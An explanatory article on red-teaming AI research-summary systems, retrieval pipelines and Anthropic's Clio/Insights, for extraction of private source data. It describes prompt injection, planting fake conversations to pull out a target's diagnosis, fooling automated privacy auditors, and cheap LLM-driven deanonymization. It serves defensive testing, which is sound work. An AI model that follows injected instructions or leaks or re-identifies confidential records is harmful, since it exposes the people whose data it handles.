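# Red-Teaming AI Research-Summary Systems for Extraction of Raw Source Data

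## How research-summary systems handle source data

A research-summary system is an AI system that answers questions about a set of source records, or summarizes them, for users who should not read the records themselves. A source record is a single raw item, such as an interview transcript, a chat, an email or a patient note. These systems are useful because they let others learn from what people said in confidence without breaking that confidence. Red teaming such a system means attacking it to find out whether an outsider could recover the source records.

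How much source text an attacker can reach depends on where that text goes inside the system. One common design, the retrieval pipeline, looks up relevant passages for each question and has a language model answer from them. Another, the aggregate-summary system, sorts many records into groups and releases only descriptions and counts of the groups.

The same invented record can go through both. A research team interviews 2,000 hospital workers about their workload. One of them, a night-shift nurse at a small rural hospital, says she once gave a patient ten times the prescribed dose of a blood thinner, that a colleague caught the error within the hour, and that she never filed a report. Her transcript is about 6,000 words long.

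### The interview in a retrieval pipeline

The usual name for this design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), comes from Patrick Lewis and colleagues' *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They connected a language model to an outside store of text so that the system's owners could update its knowledge by replacing the text.

Before any user asks a question, software cleans the transcript and cuts it into chunks, the passages that the system stores and retrieves as units. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends cutting at sentence or section boundaries, overlapping chunks slightly to preserve context, and adding metadata such as headings, timestamps and authorship. At 200 words per chunk, the nurse's interview yields about thirty chunks. Her account of the overdose fills one, and the next begins by repeating its last sentences. Both chunks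 may carry the interview date and her participant code.

An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks what nurses say about reporting mistakes, the same model turns the question into a vector, and software scores every chunk against it. A common score is the inner product. For a question vector q and a chunk vector c, each with n numbers, it is

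score(q, c) = q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + qₙcₙ

For vectors of equal length, the score is highest when they point in the same direction. The system keeps the k best-scoring chunks. The nurse never used the word "mistake", but the system keeps her passage about a wrong dose because its vector is close to the question's.

In *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval pipelines, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) warn against treating vectors as a kind of encryption just because people cannot read them. Information can leak from the vectors themselves, and each vector points back to an original chunk of text that the system has to keep. Bodea and colleagues found no work on protecting that stored text.

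In the simplest systems, software then pastes the retrieved chunks into the model's input. In the experiments in *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), software joined the five best chunks in document order, added the question and sent everything to OpenAI's GPT-5, which could reply with up to 512 tokens (word pieces). No step removes text from the chunks before they reach the model. The model's input therefore contains the nurse's own words, while the user sees only the sentence saying that several nurses described errors they had not reported. The simplest way for an operator to get summaries without quotations is to ask for them in the model's instructions, but the source text then stays secret only if the model follows those instructions.

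*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework for measuring leakage from retrieval pipelines, describes larger pipelines in which a rewriter turns the user's question into several search queries, the retriever fetches k chunks, a reranker sorts them again by relevance, a summarizer condenses them, and the answering model receives the condensed text along with the question. Operators add these parts to get better answers, but some of them also change how much leaks. The rewriter made retrieval broader and steadier, so even clumsy attack queries reached a good share of the store. The reranker made no clear difference. The summarizer cut leakage substantially, but it also made the answers less faithful to the records, a serious drawback in a system that exists to report what the records contain. The summarizer was itself a language model, so a model still read the raw text before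 the answering step.

Source text can also leak through citations and stored answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends a citation for each claim. In an interview archive, a citation that opens the passage reveals the raw text, and one that shows a participant code lets a user collect everything the system says about that participant. Bodea and colleagues list citation as a safeguard because it helps an operator trace a sensitive answer to its source. Whether citations protect or expose the data depends on who can see them. Bodea and colleagues also point to logs, conversation histories and caches, where a later query or an unauthorized reader can retrieve an answer with private content.

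### The interview in an aggregate-summary system

The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic Insights, which the AI company Anthropic uses to study how people use its Claude models. This year, Anthropic opened it to three outside research groups in a pilot (Anthropic, 2026). It was formerly called Clio, and Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) published its design, including the prompts, in *Clio*. Its source records are chats with Claude, but the design doesn't depend on that, so suppose the hospital study ran its 2,000 transcripts through the same stages.

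First, a researcher writes questions to ask of every record, which Anthropic calls facets, such as what difficulty the speaker describes. Claude reads the full transcript and answers in at most two sentences, and is instructed to leave out names, locations and all other proper nouns. The nurse's 6,000 words become something like "The speaker described a medication error and a reluctance to report it." Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the system tallies the answers to multiple-choice and numeric questions. The later stages use only these answers, not the transcript.

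An instruction to a model is weaker than a filter, though. Tamkin and colleagues print sample summaries made from a public set of chats, and one keeps the name of a computer game, Jailbreak, despite the instruction to omit proper nouns. The slip was harmless, and later stages removed the name by placing the chat in a cluster about "competitive gaming strategies and rankings".

Those stages begin with clustering. An embedding model turns each short answer into 768 numbers, and the k-means algorithm sorts the answers into k groups. It places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. This k is unrelated to the k in retrieval and can be many thousands. The system drops any cluster with too few records or too few distinct accounts, though Anthropic merges some small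 clusters to bring them over the minimum. The nurse's sentence is now grouped with, say, eighty others about unreported errors.

A larger Claude model then reads a random sample of 50 answers from the cluster, plus 50 similar answers from outside it for contrast, and writes a short title and a two-sentence description. Another Claude model, acting as a privacy auditor, grades the title and description from 1 to 5. A grade of 3 means the details might narrow the text down to a few thousand people, and the system removes anything graded below 3. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic's staff also read every cluster before release. The outside researchers received only descriptions and counts, not conversations.

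Tamkin and colleagues tested the layers on 5,000 real conversations. About 10 percent of the raw conversations contained private information, meaning a grade of 1 or 2. After the first summary the share was about 1.5 percent, and no cluster description scored 3 or lower. An automated auditor also did this grading. It had scored 98 percent on 1,237 test items, but the private items were clean descriptions into which the researchers had inserted invented private details. The result is therefore good evidence about details visible in the text, but much weaker evidence about a bland phrase that only the nurse's colleagues would recognize, because the auditor has neither the transcript nor her colleagues' knowledge. Tamkin and colleagues make no formal guarantee. They considered differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a system releases, and found it hard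 to apply to free text.

The layers can also be turned off. When Anthropic looks for abuse of its own products, it runs the system without the minimum sizes or the audit, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results back to accounts.

| Stage | What reads the material | How source text could get through |
|---|---|---|
| **Retrieval pipeline** | | |
| Indexing | Embedding model reads every chunk | Chunks and metadata sit in the database in readable form |
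| Retrieval and reranking | Search software and reranker handle whole chunks | A private passage enters the model's input because it resembles the question |
| Summarizer, if present | Language model reads whole chunks | Distinctive phrases survive the condensing |
| Answer | Language model reads chunks or their condensed form; the user reads only the answer | Quotation, close paraphrase, citations |
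| Logs | Operator's staff | Stored answers resurface later |
| **Aggregate-summary system** | | |
| Questions about each record | Language model reads the full record | A name or an odd detail stays in the short answer |
| Clustering | Embedding model reads short answers | A poor grouping leaves one person's details standing out |
| Cluster description | Language model reads sampled answers | One person's detail passes for a common theme |
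| Privacy check | Language model, and in the pilot also staff, read descriptions | Identifying details that look ordinary |
| Release | Researchers read descriptions and counts | Whatever the earlier stages missed |

### Prompt injection

In both designs a language model reads private text and instructions in the same stream of input. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in a model's input to make it follow their instructions instead of the operator's. It works because language models often struggle to tell system instructions from user data, as Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) note in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. In the direct form the attacker types the instruction as a query, and Zhang and colleagues class the existing leakage attacks on retrieval pipelines as direct. In the indirect form the attacker puts the instruction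 in content that the system will process, and Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, gives documents, tickets and web pages as examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an assistant that summarizes a user's email. A scammer sends a message with a hidden instruction, and the summary then includes a malicious link. An aggregate-summary system may offer outsiders no query box, but they can still reach it through the records. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio by planting conversations. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are building tools for indirect prompt injection.

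### What makes a test a red-team exercise

The 2023 US executive order on AI, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defined red teaming as organized testing to find an AI system's weaknesses, usually by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. Practitioners use the term more loosely. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), people at contract testing firms used it to mean simulated attacks aimed at technical risks, while a risk manager meant something closer to content moderation in advance. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria.

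A narrower definition of red-teaming is more useful for extraction. A red team imitates a specific attacker, with stated aims, knowledge and access, and tries to get source material out of the whole system, changing its approach when an attempt fails. Part of the team can be software. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual automated setup, in which one model attacks the target and another judges whether the attack worked.

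A benchmark gives every system the same fixed tasks and scores the replies in the same way. This allows comparison, but Bullwinkel and colleagues object that benchmarks measure harms people have already defined, whereas a red team can find new ones. Benchmarks and red teaming now overlap. LeakDojo is a benchmark built from red-team methods, and it runs six published attacks, with 200 queries each, against many configurations. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that red teaming was once mostly a way to learn what kinds of failure exist, but now increasingly produces success rates that people use to rank systems.

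A compliance audit checks whether the operator followed the rules that apply to it, but a system can follow every rule and still reveal people's identities. In Anthropic's pilot, the company's legal and privacy teams reviewed each study's set-up against its standards, and an outside team at Imperial College London separately tried to re-identify users from the results.

An ordinary security test, such as a penetration test, looks for faults like weak passwords, wrong permissions, or a database open to the internet. Bodea and colleagues count such faults among the leakage risks of retrieval pipelines, and every system still needs the test. But someone may be able to extract the nurse's interview without exploiting any of these faults, by logging in as a legitimate user and asking for it in the question box. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend testing the system as a whole because effective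 attacks often combine weaknesses in several parts.

A red team has to decide which outputs count as extraction. Suppose it has spent two weeks testing the system on the hospital study. One tester got the system to print three of the nurse's sentences word for word. Another got a paraphrase that included the tenfold dose and the missing report but none of her phrasing. A third got only a general remark about unreported errors at small rural hospitals, but a former colleague of the nurse could guess that it was about her.

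## The attacker a red team plays

The red team has to decide before it starts whether it is playing the nurse's former colleague or a stranger, because that determines whether the general remark about small rural hospitals counts as extraction. Security researchers call the written decision a threat model. It sets out what the attacker wants, what they already know, what they can reach, how much they can spend, and which result counts as success.

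NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Budget deserves a line of its own. Zhang and colleagues found that earlier papers on leakage from retrieval pipelines had allowed different numbers of queries, which made their results hard to compare. Three published threat models differ on every line:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Anthropic | Annamalai and colleagues |
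|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Copy as many different chunks as possible | Learn something private about an identifiable person, small group or organization | Learn one user's disease |
| Knowledge | The store's general topic | The whole method, plus public information | The models and settings, a list of possible diseases, and the user's age, gender and at least one symptom |
| Access | Sends queries and reads answers | Reads published clusters | Adds chats and reads published clusters |
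| Budget | 200 queries | For the outside red team, two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more on offer | Usually 49 planted chats per target |
| Success | Different chunks recovered, as a share of the most that 200 queries could fetch | A link to one person, or to a small enough set of candidates | The guess matches the true disease |

An attacker with more access to the system does not necessarily know more about its data. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) rates attackers on two separate scales, one for how far they can see into the system and one for how much of the data they already know. The nurse's former colleague has only a login but knows the story, which makes the colleague more dangerous to her than a skilled hacker who has never heard of the hospital.

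Even a complete threat model doesn't specify how skilled the attacker is. Zhang and colleagues tested two attacks on the same archive of company emails, with DeepSeek-V3 as the answering model. Both attacks had the same permissions and used 200 queries, but one recovered 6.8 percent of the possible maximum and the other 64.4 percent. A red team that had tried only the weaker attack would have reported that the system was fairly secure.

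### Four kinds of access

An attacker who can only query has an ordinary user's login. In *Connect the Dots* (2026), this attacker sees answers but no retrieval scores or document identifiers, cannot change the store, and tries to copy as much of it as possible without attracting attention. The attacker can use each answer to choose the next question. After learning that several nurses left errors unreported, for example, they can ask what kinds of hospital the nurses worked in, and then which drugs the nurses gave.

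An attacker who has only the published summaries can't ask the system questions. If the hospital team releases only a list of clusters, for example, the attacker can't ask for more about night shifts in rural wards. But the attacker has no deadline, because the text stays public while search tools improve and new information about the participants appears online.

Some attackers can add records. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) treats an attacker who can insert documents, but not read or delete them, as the realistic case for a retrieval pipeline. In the hospital study, this attacker would have to sit for an interview, and the recruiters might notice an impostor. In a study of chatbot use, the attacker would need only an account. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) attributes leakage to attackers who query and corruption to attackers who write. In a research-summary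 system, attackers who write can also cause leakage, because a planted record may change what the system reveals about other people's records.

A researcher who designs the study chooses the questions the system answers about every record. A question about workload would put the nurse in a large group, but one about each speaker's worst unreported error, the size of the hospital and the shift might put her in a very small one. Anthropic argues that its outside researchers have little opportunity to single someone out this way, because they never run the system themselves and Anthropic staff review the design with them. Staff also test every study first on WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models, where they should be able to spot a malicious question.

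The trial run is weaker protection than it sounds. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, because WildChat leans toward casual and creative use. Those were honest mistakes, but a dishonest question about something rare in WildChat and common in Claude conversations could pass the trial run the same way.

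The same design can pass against one of these attackers and fail against another. The Imperial College team worked from the clusters Anthropic was about to publish and re-identified nobody. Annamalai and colleagues could plant chats in a local copy of the system, and they extracted private diagnoses from it. The two results do not contradict each other, but they are not a controlled comparison because the tests used different data and very different numbers of chats. A pass against one attacker carries over to a second only if the first could do everything the second can, so a pass against someone who can only read clusters does not cover an attacker who can plant chats.

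### The motivated intruder

UK data-protection practice has a standard for how capable the attacker should be, called the "motivated intruder". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, requires organizations to test supposedly anonymous data against this intruder. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data, searches the internet, libraries and public records, and asks people who might know more. Examples include stalkers, estranged partners, investigative journalists and researchers out to prove a point. The intruder may also have permission to see the data. For valuable material such as financial records, the ICO wants organizations to consider intruders who have specialist equipment or are willing to break the law. The guidance has been under review since a new data law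 came into force in June 2025.

Under the ICO's guidance, organizations have to consider the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the technology available, but they do not have to rule out every theoretical possibility. A lucky guess does not count as a disclosure. Both limits depend on current tools, and the ICO now lists AI chatbots among the intruder's sources.

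The cost of deanonymization has already fallen a long way. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used off-the-shelf AI tools with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to particular published works. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, paid $1 to $4 per profile for work that could take a human investigator hours. They don't claim superhuman skill for their agents, since a good investigator would have noticed the same clues, but cheaper detective work is enough to change the result of a test that depends on cost and time.

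AI tools also help an intruder tell a good guess from a bad one. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had a model write 822 mock interviews based on real people, then asked 15 configurations of AI models to identify the people. The best five identified 47 to 48 percent. Two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download, so no company can cut off an intruder's access to them. For the six strongest configurations with web search, 18 to 45 percent of all proposed names were right. Among the names that the models marked as high-confidence, 89 to 97 percent were right. An intruder can therefore use the confidence ratings to separate identifications from most of the guesses that the ICO would dismiss.

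Those people were easier to find than most, because they had all introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. Among 1,250 real interviews, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. They gave the models whole transcripts, which offer an intruder much more to search for than a two-sentence cluster description does.

### Anthropic's attacker

Anthropic based the attacker in its August 2026 threat model on the ICO's intruder and assumed that this person has the most capable AI models available. The attacker has every published cluster and knows how the system works, including prompts close to the real ones. They also know the study's questions, the product it covered, the number of conversations and the length of the sampling window. They have no access to the pipeline, but they can experiment in their own chats with Claude and search the web, news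 archives, social media, public records, earlier releases from the same system and public chat collections.

Anthropic's attacker is weaker than the ICO's in one respect, because it has only the information a member of the public could reasonably obtain. The ICO tells organizations to consider what friends, relatives and colleagues know. One of the ICO's examples is an employee who works out that an absence statistic refers to a co-worker on long-term sick leave. A team that used Anthropic's threat model for the hospital interviews would leave out the nurse's colleagues, who are the people most likely to recognize the nurse.

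Anthropic also updated the document after giving it to the Imperial College team, so the published version is not exactly the one they worked from.

### Could someone plant conversations?

Anthropic considered but excluded an attacker who feeds the system their own conversations. It calls the attack possible but far too difficult for what it would yield. Annamalai and colleagues had already made the attack work on their local copy, so the dispute is over whether anyone could carry it out against the real system. Anthropic gives four main reasons for doubt, all of them checkable factual claims.

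Anthropic publishes the sampling window only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to plant chats or what the researchers were asking. A stranger could get around this by planting chats continuously, at greater expense. Insiders are a more serious problem. The three research groups in the pilot began working with Anthropic in February 2026, and the conversations in their studies date from April and May. For METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic chose a window on either side of a Claude release, and anyone familiar with METR's aims could have used the release to help guess the dates. The assumption that an attacker lacks this information holds for most outsiders but is doubtful for the partners and the people they talk to. Anthropic could test it by recording who knew the questions and dates, and when, and by asking people outside the project to guess the window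 from what was public at the time.

Random sampling is a much better defense, and its strength is a matter of arithmetic. Each pilot run drew about 250,000 conversations. If N conversations were eligible, the chance of drawing any one of them was

f = 250,000 / N

An attacker who wants m planted chats in the sample has to plant about m / f. Anthropic describes its traffic only as very large, but if N were 250 million, f would be one in 1,000. Annamalai and colleagues usually used 49 planted chats in their tests, and getting that many into the sample would require planting about 49,000. The target's conversation would also have only a one-in-1,000 chance of entering the sample, and planting more chats would not improve that. Someone who had held a hundred separate chats about the same illness would have roughly a 10 percent chance of at least one being sampled.

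On those numbers, an attacker targeting one particular person would nearly always fail. An attacker with a list of 1,000 people, willing to expose any of them, could expect to find about one in the sample. But they would have to plant a separate set of chats for each person on the list, about 49 million chats in all.

Annamalai and colleagues did not test this step, because they added each target's chat to the data directly. They did test the size of the sample, and the attack still worked on 2 percent of targets with 100,000 chats in a copy of the system running on Claude models. When they planted far more chats than the minimum, as an attacker might to allow for sampling, the planted chats landed in the same cluster as the target's about as often as before. But the model describing a cluster reads only 50 of its answers, so with 1,000 planted chats the target's answer has about a 5 percent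 chance of being read. Anthropic could settle most of this with figures it already has, by calculating f for each study and simulating draws from traffic that contains harmless marked chats.

In the attack, the planted chats make up every member of the cluster except the target, so they bring it up to the minimum size that Anthropic presents as another hurdle for them. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially for a different reason, which would also increase the cost of planting chats roughly in proportion. Requiring distinct users may help more than requiring a number of chats, because an account is harder to produce than a message. The algorithm published by Annamalai and colleagues counts only chats, so a fair test would repeat their attack with both minimums in force and estimate the cost of the accounts.

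Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) suggests that getting accounts is no great obstacle for an attacker. It describes how Chinese AI developers used networks of fake accounts to collect Claude's outputs and train their own models on them. Operators linked to Alibaba reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to another.

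Those volumes are far larger than 49,000 chats. But they came from large companies, which have far more resources than an intruder with $1,000 in credits, and Anthropic did detect them. Anthropic mostly does not specify which Claude product the accounts used, and the pilot excluded business customers and anyone connecting their own software to Claude. So the report is good evidence that people can create accounts in bulk, but weaker evidence that chats from those accounts would end up in a study. Anthropic could measure this by counting how many conversations in its past samples came from accounts it later banned as fraudulent.

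The remaining premise is that automated and human reviewers would catch a planted cluster. Annamalai and colleagues gave the system's automated privacy auditor 163 undisguised clusters from which their attack had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. They also built a disguised version to fool human readers, but did not test it on any. The Anthropic staff who reviewed the pilot's clusters never saw the underlying conversations, so they would have had to spot a planted cluster from its wording. To find out whether they can, Anthropic could slip planted clusters into a real review and count how many the staff catch and how many genuine ones they reject. It would need to repeat the test as the program grows, because it found the pilot slow and labor-intensive and hopes to run more studies at once.

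Whether the reward justifies the effort is harder to test, because it depends on who the target is and what the attacker wants. For example, a stalker and a commercial data thief would value one person's diagnosis very differently.

Annamalai and colleagues object mainly to how Anthropic divides attackers into types. Anthropic dismisses the stranger who plants chats partly because a stranger knows nothing about the study, and the malicious researcher because researchers never handle the data. But a researcher with an ordinary Claude account, or a friend of that researcher, could both know about the study and plant chats. Annamalai and colleagues are right that Anthropic's report and audit did not consider this combination, although Anthropic did discuss each half of it. The pilot's three partners were groups that Anthropic already knew and trusted, so wider access would make such people more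 common and harder to vet.

Inside knowledge removes the protection of the secret window, but it doesn't change the odds that a conversation is sampled unless the researcher can limit the study to a narrow slice of traffic. In that case, N shrinks and each conversation in the slice is more likely to be sampled. Reviewers of study designs should check for narrow slices as carefully as for intrusive questions.

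Annamalai and colleagues also believe that audits are most informative when they assume a stronger attacker than the most practical one. This is a view about what audits are for, so no experiment can settle it. A system that survives the stronger attacker will also survive weaker ones with the same kinds of access, and judgments about what is practical go out of date, as those about the price of re-identification already have. But a failure against someone with unlimited accounts tells an operator little about the actual risk to users, and the ICO asks only about means that are reasonably likely. An operator can test against the stronger attacker and still gauge the actual risk by letting the red team plant chats in a test copy to see what comes out, then separately estimating how likely a real attacker is to get that far. Anthropic's audit did not include planted chats, so only the estimate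 exists for its own system.

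## Planted test data and leakage under ordinary use

A test copy also lets the red team decide what the records contain. Suppose a tester asks the hospital system about medication errors, and the answer includes a nurse's name and phone number. A tester who doesn't know what is in the transcripts can't tell whether the system leaked the details or the language model invented them, guessed them from clues in the question, or learned them in training.

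Language models often generate made-up contact details. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, prompted GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small and fairly old language model, 5,000 times per run with sentences that invited contact details. An average run produced 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, but only 27 of them were in the model's training data. It also produced 939 that looked like phone numbers, of which 15 were in the training data. Counting every email-like string as a leak would have overstated the number of leaked addresses about sixtyfold.

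A model can guess a correct string without having memorized it. Many tests use staff emails from Enron, a US energy company, which a federal regulator released during an investigation. Enron addresses follow the pattern first.last@enron.com, so a model that has the name can work out the address. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022) excluded Enron addresses from its test for that reason. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt. When their largest model completed an email address correctly, the address overlapped with the prompt by 90 percent on average, compared with 50 percent when it failed. Some correct phone numbers came from prompts that contained a fax number only a digit or two different. Across 32 languages, almost no correct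 answers remained when the researchers kept only prompts that overlapped little with the answer.

Those studies tested what models had learned in training. Such knowledge complicates tests of a retrieval pipeline. All seven models in the study by Makhlouf and colleagues had trained on Enron emails. If a red team loads the same emails into a pipeline and one of these models prints a real address, it could have come from the store or from training. The red team can check by removing the email from the store and repeating the query. If the address still appears, the store was not needed to produce it.

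### Choosing the test records

The simplest record testers can plant is a canary, a unique string whose appearance in an output proves a leak. *ContextLeak* (2025) uses three kinds: 64 random hexadecimal digits, a false statement such as the sun rising in the west, and a string of 16 rare word fragments. The digits give the strongest proof, because a model could produce the false statement by chance.

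Random strings are poor at measuring what leaks in ordinary use, though. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) uses them as an alarm for extraction attacks because models almost never repeat them when answering normal questions. A summarizer is more likely to include a tenfold overdose than 64 random digits, because the overdose is relevant to a summary.

Results for more realistic canaries vary widely by type. In *PrivDrift*, Maldonado Romero (2026) planted personal details in 1,000 conversations and then asked three models for them. The models revealed social security and card numbers in 0 to 6 percent of attempts, but email addresses and phone numbers in 46 to 81 percent. A red team that planted only card numbers would have concluded that the models protected personal details well. These were direct requests, so the rates are weak evidence about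 leakage in summaries, but a red team should still plant several types.

Testers can also invent people. Annamalai and colleagues created patients from a synthetic medical database covering 47 diseases, had Claude write a chat for each, and added the chats to a sample of WildChat. They chose not to target real WildChat users partly because it would have been unethical. The most sensitive chats had also been removed from the dataset, and redaction made it hard to tell what an outsider would know about the remaining users. The invented patients tend to give their age, sex and medical history within a sentence or two, whereas the nurse might mention her shift early in the interview and the size of her hospital half an hour later. Synthetic records that group such details together may therefore make extraction look easier than it is. Annamalai and colleagues respond that their chats closely resemble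 real medical chats in WildChat, and that a system has to protect unusual users as well as average ones.

Public collections are more natural, but they may not match the records under test. For example, Tamkin and colleagues found that a large share of WildChat conversations were requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Some collections also contain real secrets. *The Secret Sharer* (2018), an early study of what language models memorize, found social security and credit card numbers in the Enron emails. Printing such details in a red-team report would again expose the people they belong to.

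*MedPriv-Bench* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) combines the approaches by planting invented sensitive facts in published medical case reports. The surrounding text is real, and a model cannot have learned the planted facts from the original reports.

| Test records | Realism | Ethics | Contamination (the model already knows the text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries | Low for random strings, better for invented facts | No real person at risk | Very unlikely if new for each test |
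| Synthetic people | Fair, but often too tidy | No real person at risk | Unlikely, though typical details are easy to guess |
| Public collections | High, but for a different setting | Real people, who seldom agreed to the test | Likely |
| Real records | Highest | Testers may see private material | Unlikely if the records were never public |

Another drawback of real records is that nobody has a complete list of the private details in them, so testers have to rely on a judge, such as the automated auditor that Tamkin and colleagues used.

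### The guessing baseline

A red team that tries to infer a fact will sometimes be right by chance. The guessing baseline is how often an attacker would be right without seeing the system's output. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, give the example of an attack that predicts the sex of construction workers with 98 percent accuracy. If 98 percent of construction workers are men, an attacker can match that accuracy by answering "male" every time, without learning anything about any individual worker from the data.

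Suppose the red team invents 100 nurses and tries to work out from the system's answers which drug each nurse's error involved. In 60 of the records the drug is insulin, so someone who always guesses insulin gets 60 right. The red team gets 70 right. *Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (2022), a review of privacy tests for machine learning, gives a formula for how much better than guessing that is:

advantage = (success rate − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25

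The red team got 10 more nurses right than the guesser did, a quarter of the 40 that the guesser got wrong. If the red team had assigned each nurse one of five drugs at random, the baseline would have been about 20 percent, and the same 70 correct answers would have given an advantage of about 0.63. *DeSIA* (2025) assigns its secrets at random so that the baseline is known in advance. Random assignment makes the test somewhat less realistic, because real errors involve some drugs far more than others.

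When random assignment isn't possible, the red team has to estimate the baseline, and a weak estimate can make a safe system look leaky. Francis and Wagner describe a 2014 study of an attack on a model that recommended doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The attack did 22 percent better than guessing based only on how common each answer was, but only 3 percent better than the same attack on people whose data the model had never used.

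They recommend using as a baseline the best prediction anyone could make from everyone else's records, even if no real attacker could make it. On this view, if other interviews show that night-shift nurses rarely report errors, applying that to one nurse does not leak her interview. Running the test with and without her transcript distinguishes such an inference from a leak, and also catches text learned in training. Annamalai and colleagues instead used a model's guess of each disease from the facts the attacker already knew.

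### CanaryBench

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested an aggregate-summary system in January 2026 by planting strings, called canaries, in the conversations it summarized. Mehta generated 3,000 short conversations on 24 topics and gave each a 60 percent chance of receiving a canary. The canaries were invented email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and short unique phrases. Software sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and summarized each cluster by quoting examples from it. A canary counted as leaked only if it appeared word for word in the summary.

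The same run produced two very different leak rates:

- canaries leaked: 51 / 1,835 = 2.8 percent
- clusters with a leak, among those containing canaries: 50 / 52 = 96.2 percent

Clusters with canaries contained about 35 of them on average, but each summary quoted only a few conversations. The 51 leaks came from 50 clusters, so one summary leaked two canaries and the other 49 leaked one each. Nearly every summary of these clusters leaked a canary, although nearly all the canaries stayed hidden. If the clusters were ten times as large and the summaries were the same length, the share of canaries leaked would fall to about 0.3 percent, while the share of summaries that leaked a canary would stay the same.

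A participant who wants to know the chance that her details will be published needs the first rate, about one in 36, while an operator deciding whether the summaries are fit to publish needs the second. Readers therefore need the denominator to interpret a leak rate. The second rate also depends on how many canaries the tester plants. If only 1 percent of conversations contained canaries, the software would quote just as much private text, but few of the quotations would contain a canary.

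Mehta then had the software publish only clusters of at least 25 conversations and delete strings that matched certain patterns. Leakage fell to 0 of 1,699 canaries in 32 clusters. Mehta did not test the two defenses separately, but the counts suggest that deletion mattered more. The size limit removed 20 of the 52 clusters that contained canaries. If the clusters were otherwise the same in both runs, at least 30 of the 50 that had leaked were still published, so deletion must have stopped those leaks.

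That makes the choice of patterns important. Mehta's main text lists email addresses, phone numbers, ZIP codes and "canary-like" strings. A defense that deletes canary-like strings is bound to do well on a test that counts canaries. The code in the appendix deletes only the first three, which makes the test less circular, but email addresses and phone numbers were two of the four kinds of canary. The code could also cause the test to miss a leak. If a planted street address ended in a ZIP code, the code would delete the ZIP code and leave the house number and street. The summary would no longer contain the exact canary, so the test would record no leak, although a reader could probably still find the house.

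Neither the defense nor the test would have caught a paraphrased identifier. If a summary retold the nurse's story in new words, it could include her shift, her small rural hospital and the tenfold dose. It would still contain no email address, phone number or ZIP code for the defense to delete, and no exact string for the test to count. The test would show zero leakage with or without the defenses. Mehta acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't measure paraphrase and that pattern matching misses descriptions of people.

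Maldonado Romero used a language model as judge to look for partial and indirect disclosures, and counting these raised the measured share of leaking conversations by at most 1.1 percentage points. But the secrets were all numbers and email addresses, which are hard to paraphrase. A better test of the defenses would plant facts as well as strings, and would withhold some canary types from whoever builds the defense. It would also include keyword summaries, which Mehta recommends as a safer alternative without reporting results for them.

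### Summaries written under privacy instructions

The software in CanaryBench copies text by design, but most research-summary systems have a language model write in its own words, often with instructions to leave out personal details. *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?* (Hughes, Ma and Aletras, 2024) is an early study of how well such instructions work. The researchers took anonymized hospital records and asylum cases, had OpenAI's GPT-4o fill in invented identities, and asked six models for summaries.

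Two doctors also summarized 74 of the hospital records. The leak rate in their summaries was 4 percent for gender and zero for names, dates, locations and race. GPT-4o also revealed no names or dates, but its leak rate was 8 percent for gender and 12.4 percent for location. Pronouns often revealed the patient's gender, and automatic detectors missed some of them.

Human raters then read summaries that the two models that had leaked least wrote of 100 documents. They found personal details from the source in five cases and details that were not in the source in 13. One summary included part of a hospital record that Hughes and colleagues could not trace, and they suggested that the model had either invented it or seen it in training. Without the original documents, the raters might have counted all of these details as leaks.

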